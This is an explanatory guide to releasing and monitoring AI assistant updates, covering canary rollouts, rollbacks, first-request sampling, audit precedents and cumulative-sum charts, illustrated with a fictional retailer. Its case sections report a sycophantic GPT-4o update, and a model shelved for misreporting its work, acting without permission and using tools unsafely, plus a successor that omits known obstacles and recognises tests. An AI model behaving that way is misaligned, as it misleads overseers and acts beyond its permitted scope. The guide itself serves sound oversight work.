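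It also assumes that requests are independent, and several requests from one user usually aren't. A person who asks five questions about the same tax form may get five bad answers for one reason. In the extreme case, a single customer's automated script could account for all 20 extra bad answers on the first day. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, the factor by which repeated requests reduce the effective amount of data:

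```
design effect = 1 + (requests per user − 1) × correlation within a user
```

Suppose 2,000 users send five requests each, with a correlation of 0.2 between answers to the same user. The design effect is 1.8, so the 10,000 requests carry about as much information as 5,600 independent ones, and z falls from 1.8 to 1.4. If the same users return the next day and send five more requests each, the design effect rises to 2.8, and z after two days is only about 1.5, instead of the 2.6 that independent requests would give. Adding users would help far more than collecting more requests from the same ones.

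It is better to assign each user to a version at random than to assign each request separately, because a customer could otherwise switch versions in the middle of a conversation. The uncertainty should then be calculated by user.

The comparison group for a canary should be users of the old version on the same days. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often varied more while a single model was in service than between successive models, although changes to prompts and other settings may explain some of that. An engineer who compared this week's canary with last month's average could easily blame the new version for a difference caused by a change in what people were asking.

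### Deciding when to stop

The retailer has only 10,000 requests a day. A 1% canary would receive one question about a dangerous product every two days, so the retailer needs a larger share. It writes the whole plan before the rollout starts:

```
release          support-assistant 120 (system prompt v43)
internal use     20 staff, 3 days
shadow run       all requests, 2 days, refunds disconnected
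canary           10% of customers, 7 days
wider share      50% of customers, held for a 7-day soak
comparison       customers on release 118 in the same days
roll back        one dangerous-product answer lacks the warning
pause            bad answers are 0.3 points above release 118
who may stop     any engineer or support lead on duty
who may go on    head of product safety, with a written reason
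```

Like the rollback condition for v42, the pause limit can be more sensitive than a significance test. With a limit of z = 1.5, for example, a single check would pause a harmless release about 7% of the time. Checking every hour would make such a pause more likely, so the plan should also set the number of checks.

Anyone on duty should be able to stop the rollout, but only one named person should be able to resume it.

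During the canary week, about 35 questions about dangerous products will reach v43, and staff can read every answer. If v43 drops the warning from one answer in ten, they have a 97% chance of seeing at least one omission. If it drops one in 100, the chance is 30%, rising to 88% after the week at 50%. The soak period also covers a weekend and gives customers time to complain about an answer they acted on several days earlier. A delivery question that people ask only before Christmas will not come up in an October soak.

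A new version may still cause serious harm even if none appeared during the soak. If the large chatbot handles 70,000 canary requests in a week without a case, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is about 3 in 70,000. At full traffic, that limit would still allow about 43 cases a day. The operator has to weigh this risk against the downsides of waiting, especially when the new version fixes a known danger.

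A live test can mislead even when the sample is adequate. When Nubank later tried a different model, the share of cases completed without human help rose by 8.82 points. Alcobaça and colleagues describe the new model as matching the old one on customer satisfaction, but the 95% interval for the difference ran from a loss of 3.97 points to a gain of 1.55. An operator willing to accept a loss of no more than 2 points could not have passed the new model on that measure.

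Some operators release a feature to selected groups first instead of to a random share of users. OpenAI planned to offer GPT-6 Astra's advanced cybersecurity functions to a group of testers first and widen access for defensive work later. This limits who could misuse the functions, but vetted testers differ from the public, so their use is weaker evidence of how everyone else will behave.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

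An OpenAI update to GPT-4o, then one of the main models in ChatGPT, made the model sycophantic despite tests, expert review and a small live trial. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how the company prepared such updates. Engineers tested many training adjustments separately, then combined them and evaluated the resulting model. They ran offline tests of skills such as mathematics and coding, and experienced staff talked with the model ("vibe checks"). Safety tests, which could block a launch, dealt mostly with malicious users, though OpenAI also checked answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide. A small A/B test then compared users' ratings, preferences and usage.

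The April update changed the reward signals, the scores that determine which replies training makes more likely. OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and made changes involving memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first and shorter account, had said only that the company focused too much on short-term feedback. It also described thumbs ratings as an established part of OpenAI's training, so it isn't clear how new the signal was.

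The offline tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model, but some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, yet the hands-on testing did not explicitly cover it and no launch test measured it. The company had to choose between the test results and the expert testers' impressions, and it launched the update.

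The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day, when ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI watched early usage for two days, in effect running a soak period after full release. By Sunday the problem was clear. Late that night, engineers edited the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday 28 April they began returning traffic to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable. When a rollback takes a day, a quick, untested prompt edit may be worth the risk in the meantime.

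A slower rollout would have exposed fewer people, but it might not have changed the decision. The update had already passed a small live test, and it would probably have passed a longer one that used the same measures. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, considers the biggest mistake to be letting automated tests and A/B results override the expert testers' judgment.

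OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems such as deception, unreliability and personality faults as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B results looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its offline and live tests, and sometimes invite volunteers to try a model early. It said it would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. In its first account, it had said it would change how it collected feedback to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

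### Why approval can favour flattery

Suppose a user asks ChatGPT whether to leave a secure job and spend her savings on opening a café. One answer praises her courage, and another points out that her budget leaves out rent. She may well rate the first higher, because she does so within seconds and would only discover the missing rent months later. A two-week A/B test would end long before then. Even if she later regrets opening the café, she may not connect that with the chatbot's answer, let alone go back and change her rating.

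With a larger sample, OpenAI would know more precisely which answer people preferred at that moment, but not which answer was better for them. The A/B test was also not independent of the training, because OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings both as a reward signal and as a measure in the test. A model that had learned to win approval would therefore do well.

Approval is still useful evidence about faults that people can see, and customers will quickly mark down an answer that is rude or in the wrong language. But they won't notice the absence of a fact they don't know, so v42 might have received excellent ratings from people who never learned that faulty goods were an exception. For a personality change, testers could describe the same quarrel from each person's point of view and check whether the model always sides with the person asking.

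### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model because of internal test results. In Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, says the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, at times failing to report accurately what it had and hadn't done. Jain says it also went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed the decision the same day.

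The launch had been days or weeks away, and the model was better than earlier ones at completing difficult tasks without help. Jain told the Wall Street Journal, whose report Mint carried, that keeping a model within its permitted scope trades off against stopping it from giving up too easily. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on "laziness" but become worse at staying within scope.

This decision fits the promise OpenAI made after the GPT-4o update, but it was easier than the one the company faced in 2025, when only some testers' sense that something was off counted against the launch. In 2026, test results showed that the new model was worse than the old one. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell from the Astra case whether the company would now stop a launch because of testers' unease if all the test results looked good.

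OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November 2026, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The new model did not solve the whole problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "Blocker Deception". According to the card's summary, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra and a smaller model, Sol, performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". Honest reporting was one of the two areas in which GPT-6.1 Astra had fallen short, so a decline there did not automatically block a release. The decline may have been smaller this time, or OpenAI may have judged it less serious.

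OpenAI also found that the new models were easier to trick into breaking their rules, and it adjusted what they refuse before releasing them. Infobae reports that the company is investigating why the models omit obstacles. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which thezvi argues makes unchanged scores on alignment tests less reassuring.

### What a rollback leaves behind

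A rollback changes which version answers future requests, but it doesn't remove what the faulty version has already written or undo what people have done because of it.

Open conversations are the most immediate problem. If v43 wrongly told a customer that her kettle was too old to return, v41 will read that reply when she writes again and may repeat the mistake. Some assistants also keep a memory, a set of notes carried between conversations. A note such as "customer not entitled to a replacement" could mislead the old version for months. In the GPT-4o case, OpenAI said that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

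Caches cause a similar fault. To save money, the retailer might store answers to common questions and reuse them without calling the model. After a rollback, customers could keep receiving v43's answers from the cache while every dashboard showed v41 running. If the software labels each stored answer and memory note with its release number, engineers can delete or recheck everything that release 120 produced.

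The same labels help staff follow up on the assistant's actions, which deleting a record won't undo. The assistant may have refused refunds, sent emails or changed delivery addresses, and a customer may have gone on using a leaking kettle. Staff need a list of affected people so they can contact them, reopen refused claims and warn anyone who may still be in danger. If the operator trains models on customer ratings, it should also set aside those from the faulty release. Otherwise, thousands of positive ratings for flattery could shape the next update, even after the rollback.

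Rolling back only part of a release can create a combination that nobody has tested. OpenAI's Sunday-night prompt edit was meant for the sycophantic model, and the company doesn't say in either account whether it removed the edit after restoring the old model. Returning to a complete release record avoids this problem but also removes the new release's improvements. Suppose release 120 includes a new input classifier that blocks a recently discovered way of extracting customers' addresses. Going back to release 118 would restore the safety warnings but make that attack possible again.

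The retailer could have avoided this by releasing the classifier first and the prompt a week later. If the two must be released together, engineers can prepare a fallback release with the old prompt and the new classifier, and run the regression suite on it before release 120 reaches any customers.

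## Why the first requests after an approved change are sampled

At nine o'clock on Monday 19 October, the retailer's release tool begins sending 10% of customers to release 120, which contains the new prompt, v43. If a fault left those customers on the old prompt, v41, staff would spend the next seven days comparing release 118 with itself. They would find no difference, see the usual safety warnings in the answers, and widen the rollout, believing that v43 had passed its first test on customers.

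In first-request sampling, someone inspects the first live requests that the system serves after a change takes effect, to check that the approved version is running.

### How the check works

An engineer starts with the effective time, the moment the change went live. She takes it from the release tool's record because a release may start later than planned.

She then lists the paths a request can take. The retailer sells in Britain and Ireland, through a website and a phone app, to ordinary customers and to paying members. Each combination may have its own servers or settings. The route also sends short and long questions to different models, so there are 16 paths (2 × 2 × 2 × 2).

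For each path, she searches the log, where the software records every request and the versions that handled it. She wants the first request after the effective time from a customer in the 10% group. She then compares the log entry with the release record, line by line. This fictional entry is for a long question that an Irish member sent through the app at 11:26:

| Item | Release record 120 | Log entry |
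|---|---|---|
| Model | large-2026-08-14 | large-2026-08-14 |
| Route | rules v9 | rules v9 |
| System prompt | v43, fingerprint e52b7d | v41, fingerprint 7c1e09 |
| Input classifier | v12, blocks at 0.80 | v12, blocks at 0.80 |
| Output classifier | v7, blocks at 0.65 | v7, blocks at 0.65 |
| Content policy | v5 | v5 |
| Data retention | 30 days | 30 days |

The last line, which the retailer has added since release 118, sets how long the system keeps each conversation. A wrong value would not change the assistant's answers, so nobody could discover the error by talking to the assistant.

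The other 15 entries match in full, but this one has the wrong prompt. The engineer pauses the rollout on this path and looks for the cause, perhaps a server that has kept a copy of v41. She doesn't need statistics to justify the pause, because a model's randomness can change the wording of its answer but not the fingerprint of its prompt.

Finally, she reads the answers. The Irish member had asked about a sparking toaster, and the assistant told him to unplug it and explained how to get a replacement. An engineer who read only the answer would have passed it, although it came from the wrong version.

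### The right version can still behave badly

A first request can show which version is running on its path at that moment, but it is much weaker evidence of how well that version behaves. If v43 drops the warning from a tenth of its answers about dangerous products, the fault appears in only one answer in 2,000, and the 16 first requests would have less than a 1% chance of including it. The regression suite and the canary week are far better at finding such faults.

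Reading the answers is still worth a few minutes because it can reveal obvious faults that the release record doesn't cover, such as a blank reply, a reply in the wrong language, or one that begins "Dear {first_name}". If the versions match and an answer is merely poor, the engineer can pass it to the staff grading the canary's answers, who count it with the rest. If an answer about a dangerous product omits the warning, it triggers the rollback condition, whoever finds it.

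### Why the first request and not a later one

A wrong setting usually affects every request on its path, so one request is usually enough to expose it if the whole path uses one stored prompt. If several servers each hold their own copy, the first request may miss the error. For example, if one server in ten still has the old prompt, v41, the first request has a 90% chance of reaching a correct server, and the engineer would then pass the path by mistake. She can avoid this by checking the first request on each server.

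Early checking also limits how many requests a wrong version affects. The canary receives about 1,000 requests a day, so a wrong prompt on every path would affect about 125 requests by noon and 7,000 by the end of the week. But early sampling only helps if someone compares the entries promptly. An auditor who pulls the first request the following January can establish what happened in October, but by then every affected customer has had the wrong version. Quiet paths can also delay the check, because a path with 1% of the traffic gets about ten canary requests a day, and the first may not arrive for hours.

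A fixed selection rule stops anyone from picking a flattering example. If v43 were reaching only a tenth of the canary's requests, an engineer could still find about 100 correct log entries on the first day and show one to her manager. She can't choose the entry if the rule is to inspect the first request after the effective time. A random draw would also prevent her from choosing, and a fixed rule is predictable. An engineer who knows that someone will inspect the first request can send it herself, through a server she has just checked.

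Auditors have dealt with the same problem. In its early Auditing Standard No. 2, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates the auditors of US listed companies, told auditors to vary their tests from year to year so that companies couldn't predict them. The retailer could similarly add a few randomly chosen requests to the first ones it samples. It should also exclude staff accounts by a rule it writes beforehand, and have someone other than the releasing engineer pull the sample.

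The last reason to sample the first request is to check the recorded time of the switchover. If v43 was recorded as live from 09:00 but went live at 11:30, a request from 09:01 would reveal the error, but one from the afternoon would not. Staff will use the recorded time to separate old complaints from new ones, so with the wrong time they would blame v43 for answers that v41 gave. The engineer can also pull the last request before 09:00. If it already shows v43, somebody released the prompt early, possibly before anyone had approved it.

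This comparison needs some tolerance. Clocks on different servers may differ by a second or two, and a server may finish a request under v41 that it received just before the switch. The retailer may also finish conversations already in progress on the old version. The rule should cover only conversations that begin more than perhaps a minute after the effective time.

Of these purposes, only checking the time requires sampling the first request. For the others, the tenth request after nine o'clock would work about as well, provided the rule specified it in advance.

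### The auditor's test of one

Accountants have long drawn conclusions from a single transaction. In an audit, a control is a step that prevents or catches errors, such as software that blocks payment of an invoice without a matching order. A clerk who checks invoices against orders by hand may get tired or distracted, so an auditor examines many of the clerk's decisions. Software applies the same rule each time, so Auditing Standard No. 2 allowed that testing "a single operation of an automated control" may be sufficient in some circumstances.

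The standard also required the company's general controls over information technology, such as those over who can change a program, to be working. Without them, the result would soon be out of date. If any employee could edit the retailer's prompt without approval, the engineer could not infer from a correct log entry at 09:01 that the prompt was still correct at 09:05.

Under the same paragraph, auditors were to test more as a control became more complex or required more judgment. In an AI product, loading a stored prompt is a fixed step, so one example may be enough to check it, but the model's answer varies from run to run, so checking it takes more than one.

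*Auditing Applications Part 2* (2019), a guide for auditors of computer systems, suggests that testing one case might be enough for a program with only two outcomes, such as approved or not approved. Many programs have more outcomes, and the accountancy publication Insight Magazine treats each scenario a program can follow as a separate element of the control. It advises auditors to test cases that produce a warning or a refusal as well as successful ones, because the unsuccessful cases provide greater assurance.

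That is a good reason to sample every path, but the retailer's check doesn't ensure this. Most first requests will be harmless questions that the input classifier allows through. Their log entries show that version 12 is installed, but not that it blocks anything. The engineer should also find the first blocked request and the first one that the assistant passed to a person. If no customer has triggered the classifier by the end of the day, she can send it a known attack herself.

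HITRUST's handbook for assessors combines a single live example with an inspection of the settings. *A 11 Automated Control Testing Example* concerns software that lets employees connect to a company's systems from home. The assessor checks that its configuration requires a password and an authenticator app, then follows one user through the login. Both steps are needed because the configuration might not be the one in force, and one successful login wouldn't prove that the software always requires the password and the app.

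### What AS 2201 adds about later requests

Testing a single item shows only how a control worked at the time of the test. PCAOB's *AS 2201* (2007) explains when an auditor may keep relying on that result. Its Appendix B calls this benchmarking and limits it to entirely automated controls.

The auditor first tests the control to establish a baseline. The next year, she may skip that test if the general controls over program changes, access and computer operations are still effective and she has verified that the control itself hasn't changed. A report showing when programmers compiled the live programs can serve as evidence that it hasn't. Under the standard, she should consider how reliable this report is, how stable the application is, and whether she can match the control to a defined program.

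It also warns that an unchanged program can depend on files, tables and parameters. Its example is a program that calculates interest from a table of rates. Editing the table changes the result, so a compilation date from two years ago doesn't show that the program still behaves as it did then. In an AI product, the system prompt plays much the same role as the table.

For the retailer, the first request after each change provides a new baseline. The engineer can extend the result to later requests on that path only while the release record stays the same and she can show that nobody has altered the parts the record lists. Benchmarking suits purchased software especially well when the program is very unlikely to change, for instance because the vendor doesn't let customers alter the source code. A hosted model is purchased software too, but its provider can change it, so a fixed snapshot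 comes much closer to meeting this condition than an alias does.

Baselines also need renewing, though the PCAOB sets no fixed period. The consultancy Protiviti (2022) describes three years as generally appropriate, with a new baseline after significant configuration changes. An AI product that changes every fortnight would rarely keep a baseline for close to three years.

A control can fail even when no one has changed it. The standard gives the example of a program that assumes every amount in a file is positive and stops working when negative amounts arrive. If the retailer began selling electric bicycles, the assistant might give advice about their batteries that staff had written for toasters. Comparing versions wouldn't reveal the problem, because every line in the log could still match the release record.

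### First batches, first parts and smoke tests

Drug manufacturing has a closer parallel in timing. The FDA, the US drug regulator, publishes non-binding guidance for makers of active pharmaceutical ingredients, the substances that give medicines their effect. It recommends that manufacturers evaluate a proposed change, classify it if that helps, and have their quality unit approve it. Once the change is in place, they should evaluate "the first batches produced or tested under the change". The guidance also covers changes to computer software.

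A laboratory can learn a good deal about the quality of what a new process makes by measuring the impurities in the first batch. One chatbot answer covers a single customer's question and gives far less material to judge from, so the drug rule is a better precedent for checking early than for checking only once. The guidance also covers effects that take time to appear. After a critical change, manufacturers can store samples under conditions that speed up ageing to find out whether the product still lasts until its expiry date.

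Factories use first article inspection when they start making a new or altered part. After a worker sets up the machine, an inspector measures one of the first parts against the drawing before full production continues. If the worker has set a drill 2 millimetres too far to the left, every hole will be in the wrong place, so measuring one part is enough to find the error. The inspection won't find problems that develop later, such as a drill bit that becomes blunt after 5,000 holes.

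A smoke test is a quick check of whether a new version's basic functions work. A tester might open the retailer's website, ask the assistant a question and confirm that an answer appears. She can do this before any customer arrives, so it exposes fewer people to a faulty change than waiting for a live request. However, her test account may follow a different path from a customer's. On 19 October, a smoke test from the office might have reached a correct server in Britain and missed the old prompt in Ireland, so the retailer has reason both to run smoke tests and to sample the first live requests.

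### How much of this is documented for AI

COSO, a private body whose framework companies use to design internal controls, commissioned *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (Emett, 2026) to adapt that framework to generative AI. COSO lists frequent configuration changes among the technology's risks, and the guidance treats prompts, thresholds and links to company data as critical settings that need approval and a version history.

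One of its examples comes close to first-request sampling. An AI agent matches entries in a company's accounts and posts a match automatically if its confidence is above a threshold. Changing the threshold requires approval from several people, a logged record and "post-change sampling to confirm accuracy", followed by regular monitoring. The sampling is meant to check the agent's behaviour, specifically whether it still makes correct matches. The example doesn't specify the sample's size or require it to include the first items.

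Emett wants important systems to keep logs of prompts, outputs, system messages, model versions and parameters. If a company uses an AI system's output as evidence for its financial controls, it should document why it chose its sample and how it resolved any exceptions. An engineer could use these records to check the first requests after a change.

First-request sampling is a descriptive name for a practice assembled from older ones, not a requirement taken from an AI standard. The documents describe testing a single automated operation, evaluating first batches, and sampling after an AI setting changes. The rule that an operator should inspect the first live request on each path of an AI product is inferred from these practices. The inference is plausible for settings, but the documents don't measure how many bad releases the rule would catch.

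### How many requests to inspect

The number of requests needed depends on how many of them a fault affects. If a fault affects a share p of requests, each request has a 1 − p chance of being unaffected. The chance that n independent requests are all unaffected is that number multiplied by itself n times, so

```
chance of catching the fault = 1 − (1 − p)^n
```

To find the sample size for a 95% chance, the engineer sets the formula equal to 0.95 and solves for n:

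```
n = log(0.05) ÷ log(1 − p), rounded up
```

| Share of requests affected | Chance with 1 request | Chance with 20 requests | Requests needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| 50% | 50% | over 99.9% | 5 |
| 10% | 10% | 88% | 29 |
| 0.8% | 0.8% | 15% | 373 |
| 0.05% | 0.05% | 1% | 5,990 |

The 0.8% row matches the share of Claude Sonnet 4 requests that Anthropic's routing fault initially sent to the wrong servers. An engineer who inspected 20 random requests would have had about a 15% chance of including one of them. The last row represents the missing safety warning, which affects one answer in 2,000. For a fault that rare, inspecting 20 requests is little better than inspecting one.

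The formula assumes that the engineer draws requests independently and at random from all those the fault could affect. First requests don't meet that assumption because they all come from the same short period. If a fault appears only under the evening's heavier load, the first 373 requests of the morning might all be fine. Repeated requests from one customer also add less information than requests from different customers, as they do in a canary release.

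Choosing requests by path has an advantage that the formula doesn't account for. Suppose the wrong prompt affects every request on a single path that carries 1% of the traffic. With 16 random requests, the engineer would have about a 15% chance of catching it. With one request from each of the 16 paths, she would be certain to catch it, as long as her list of paths was complete. Completing the list is therefore a better use of her time than collecting a second and third request from the busiest path.

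Software could compare every log entry with the release record instead of sampling. If the logs recorded the relevant setting, a small program could easily check all 10,000 of the retailer's daily requests and find even a fault that affected only 0.8% of them. A person would still need to examine a few requests, because the log or the program's copy of the release record may be wrong. Sampling is also more practical for an outside auditor, who may not have permission to read every customer's conversation.

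### Faults that an early request can miss

Some faults depend on the cache. If engineers empty it before a release, the first request may be unusually slow because the system has to load everything afresh, and this could look like a fault in the release. An empty cache may also hide a real fault. If the software sometimes gives one customer an answer that it stored for another, the first customer can't receive someone else's answer because none has been stored yet.

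If the engineers forget to empty the cache, the first customer may get an answer stored from v41, and the log may list the currently installed model version or none. The engineers should record whether each answer came from the cache so that they can inspect the first fresh answer and the first cached one on each path.

The earliest requests may also be unlike the rest. At nine on a Monday, they might come from customers whose weekend deliveries failed to arrive. At three in the morning, the first may come from a monitoring program that sends the word "test" every minute. The engineer can still use these requests to check which prompt is running, provided that the program's requests take the same path as a customer's, but they are a poor basis for judging the quality of the answers.

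A partial rollout makes it harder to choose which requests to sample. With 10% of customers on release 120, the first request after nine o'clock will probably come from someone who should still have v41. The engineer needs to know the customer's assigned release before she can tell whether the entry is wrong. She should also sample a few customers outside that 10%, in case v43 has reached them too. If it has, the new prompt is reaching more people than the retailer planned, and the comparison between the two groups is unreliable.

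Each wider stage needs its own check. When the rollout moves from 10% to 50%, the retailer may bring more servers into use, and the first requests from the canary provide no evidence about those servers. After a rollback, the engineer should also confirm that the first requests use release 118 again.

Other faults appear only later in a conversation, for example after a customer has sent 30 messages or returned from an hour's silence, so the first requests can't expose them. The engineer can imitate some of these conditions before release by replaying long conversations and leaving test sessions open overnight. To catch the remaining faults, the retailer has to keep monitoring in the days after release.

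### The requested version and the served version

A log can match the release record even when a different model answered the request. When a customer sends a question, the retailer's software may write "large-2026-08-14" in the log before it contacts the model. If that model is overloaded, another program may redirect the question to the small one. The small model then answers the customer, but the log still names the large one because the software recorded the version it requested.

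The engineer's comparison would then be circular. The release tool copies the model name from the release record into the software's settings, and the software copies it from there into the log, so the engineer would be comparing the name in the release record with a copy of itself. Checking more entries this way would not reveal the fault. Auditors who use benchmarking have a similar problem, because compilation dates help them only if those dates are reported reliably.

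To fix this, each part of the system can record its own version as it does the work. The server that receives the assembled prompt can compute the fingerprint from the text it received. The classifier can return its version and threshold along with its score. The model's server can attach its identifier to the answer, and the log can store that identifier beside the requested name. An engineer can test this before release by sending a trial request to the wrong model. If the log still shows the intended model, it can't be used for the check.

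The retailer doesn't run the model's servers, so it relies partly on the provider to tell it which version answered. The provider's response might name the exact snapshot or just repeat the name in the request. If the retailer requests an alias and gets the same alias back, it still doesn't know the version. It could ask a fixed set of questions that the old and new snapshots usually answer differently, but because answers vary, the results would only suggest which one answered.

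Data retention is even harder to confirm from a log. An entry of "30 days" on 19 October shows how long the system is set to keep the conversation, but not whether it will delete it on time. The engineer can keep the identifiers of the 16 first requests and search for those conversations after 18 November. If any are still in the main database, a backup or the provider's records, the retailer has kept customers' messages for longer than it approved.

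## Sampling in the days and weeks after a change

Release 120 gets through its canary week and its soak period, and on Monday 2 November the retailer moves all its customers to it. First-request checks have confirmed that the new prompt, v43, is running. By then v43 has handled about 42,000 requests (1,000 a day for a week, then 5,000 a day for another). A fault that affects one answer in 10,000 has probably occurred about four times already. Unless the fault concerned a dangerous product, probably no one has reviewed those answers.

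Later sampling gives staff more chances to see such a fault and covers conditions that the rollout didn't include. A customer in a dispute about a sofa may keep returning to the same conversation for a fortnight. In January, people who received presents from the shop will ask about returns without an order number. The assistant can also slowly get worse without a new release, for example if its help pages go out of date or the model's provider changes something.

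### A sampling plan for the retailer

The support team has about two and a half hours a day to read answers, enough for 150 at a minute each. The plan also includes automatic tests and customers' reports.

| Source | Amount per day | What it finds well | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of ordinary answers | 100 | Common faults of any kind | Rare faults |
| Answers about dangerous products | All, about 50 | Missing warnings | Risks that nobody has named |
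| Fixed test questions | 60, replayed each night | Changes in the assistant itself | Behaviour that the questions don't touch |
| Customer reports | However many arrive | Faults that nobody expected | Faults that customers can't see |

Because dangerous-product questions are rare, staff read all the answers to them and take a random 100 from the other 9,950. They then have to correct for this when they estimate how often the assistant goes wrong. Suppose that in one week they find some fault, perhaps only a wrong phone number, in 35 of 350 answers about dangerous products and in 14 of 700 ordinary answers. Simply adding these up gives 49 bad answers out of 1,050, or 4.7%. That is too high, because staff read every high-risk answer but only about one in 100 of the rest. Each ordinary answer has to stand for 99.5 answers:

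```
estimated bad answers = 35 × 1 + 14 × 99.5 ≈ 1,428
estimated rate        = 1,428 ÷ 70,000     ≈ 2.0%
```

The estimate depends mostly on those 14 answers, so it is rough. The 95% interval for ordinary answers runs from about 1.2% to 3.3%.

Software finds the high-risk questions by searching for words such as "smoke" and "shock", so it may miss a customer who writes that her toaster "went bang". If it misses ten such questions a day, the random sample will include one of them about every ten days. The random sample is therefore worth keeping, even though the high-risk answers contain more faults.

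Staff should read long conversations in full, because a contradiction at message 25 may be visible only to someone who has read message 3. If staff pick answers at random but want a rate per conversation, they also need different weights, because a conversation with 30 answers is selected 30 times as often as one with a single answer.

The fixed questions are the 60 about faulty and dangerous goods from the impact review. Because their wording never changes, a lasting change in the answers suggests that the assistant has changed, rather than what customers ask. If live answers get worse while the replayed ones stay the same, customers may have started asking different things. The replay has to follow the same path as a customer's request, but with refunds disconnected.

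The number of customer reports doesn't measure how often the assistant fails. If complaints double in a week, the assistant may have become worse, or a designer may have made the "report a problem" button larger. If each report includes the release number, staff can at least see whether the complaints began with a particular change.

### Limits on reading customers' conversations

Customers may tell a shop's AI assistant about an injury or a debt, and few expect an engineer to read the conversation. NIST's March report on monitoring AI systems after release (NIST, 2026) is based on three workshops and a literature review. A summary of the report by the consultancy iason lists privacy among the factors that complicate monitoring, along with cost, a shortage of expert staff and logs scattered across systems.

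The retailer can reduce the intrusion by having software remove names, addresses and order numbers before anyone reads an answer, though the story of an accident may still identify a person. A language model could instead grade the conversations and report counts, with staff reading only the conversations it fails and a small share of those it passes. The retailer could also read only the conversations of customers who agree to it, but the sample would then represent only those customers, who may ask different questions from everyone else.

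The retailer deletes conversations after 30 days, so by late November those from the canary week are gone. If staff notice a slow decline in December, they can't reread October's answers to find out when it began. They can keep the grades, the type of fault and the release number, provided these don't identify anyone. They can also keep every answer to the fixed questions for years, because those questions contain no customer's words.

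### The cost of looking repeatedly

An engineer who tests for a difference once at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. If she tests again each day as the data build up, she gets more chances to be wrong. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe studied how quickly this risk grows in a 1969 paper on repeated significance tests. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, gives these figures for two equally good treatments and evenly spaced tests:

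| Number of looks, each at 5% | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

Ten separate experiments would give at least one false alarm about 40% of the time. The figure is lower for ten looks at one experiment because each look reuses earlier data, so the results tend to agree. With enough looks, though, a false alarm becomes certain.

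Pocock's table assumes measurements that follow a normal distribution, while the retailer counts good and bad answers. Statistics in Seattle's *Weekend at Bernoulli's* (2014) simulated the yes-or-no case that Armitage and his coauthors had calculated, with a test after every observation. After 100 observations, about 23% of the simulations had produced a false alarm, compared with Pocock's 37% for 100 tests. Very small samples of yes-or-no results can seldom reach the 5% level, so the earliest tests are less likely to raise a false alarm. If the retailer collects hundreds of answers between tests, its risk should be closer to Pocock's figures.

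When the number of looks is known in advance, the correction is simple. For ten looks, Pocock's method tests at the 1.06% level at each look, which keeps the overall risk of a false positive at 5%. *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025) reports almost the same threshold, 1.07%, from McPherson's paper. McPherson also said that researchers should fix the number and timing of looks beforehand. Pocock applied his method to a lymphoma trial with five planned looks. At the last look, the difference between the two drug combinations was significant at 5% but not at the required 1.58%, so he called it interesting but inconclusive.

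The retailer could use this correction to compare releases 118 and 120 during the two-week rollout. After that, monitoring has no planned end, so the number of looks to correct for isn't fixed.

### A cumulative-sum chart for ordinary answers

A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart suits indefinite monitoring. It adds up small daily excesses over a normal level, so several slightly bad days in a row can trigger an alarm even if no single day would.

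The retailer needs a baseline, and its past grading shows that about 2% of ordinary answers are bad. In a random sample of 100, that means two a day on average. The team decides that it wants to hear about a doubling to 4%, or four a day. The reference value lies roughly halfway between, at three. (An exact calculation gives 2.9.) Each evening, software subtracts three from the day's count of bad answers and adds the result to a running total, which it never lets fall below zero:

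```
new total = max(0, old total + bad answers today − 3)
alarm if the new total is 6 or more
```

The chart might look like this in mid-November:

| Day | Bad answers in 100 | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Mon 9 November | 2 | 0 |
| Tue 10 November | 4 | 1 |
| Wed 11 November | 1 | 0 |
| Thu 12 November | 5 | 2 |
| Fri 13 November | 3 | 2 |
| Sat 14 November | 5 | 4 |
| Sun 15 November | 4 | 5 |
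| Mon 16 November | 4 | 6, alarm |

Five or more bad answers in 100 would turn up by chance on about one day in 20, so nobody would have worried about Thursday on its own.

The team chose the limit of six by calculating how often the chart would raise an alarm. If the true rate stays at 2%, a false alarm comes about once every 460 days on average. If the rate doubles when the total is at zero, the alarm comes after about six days. A jump to 10% has about a two-thirds chance of triggering an alarm on the first day. Lowering the limit to five would catch the doubling about a day sooner but roughly halve the time between false alarms.

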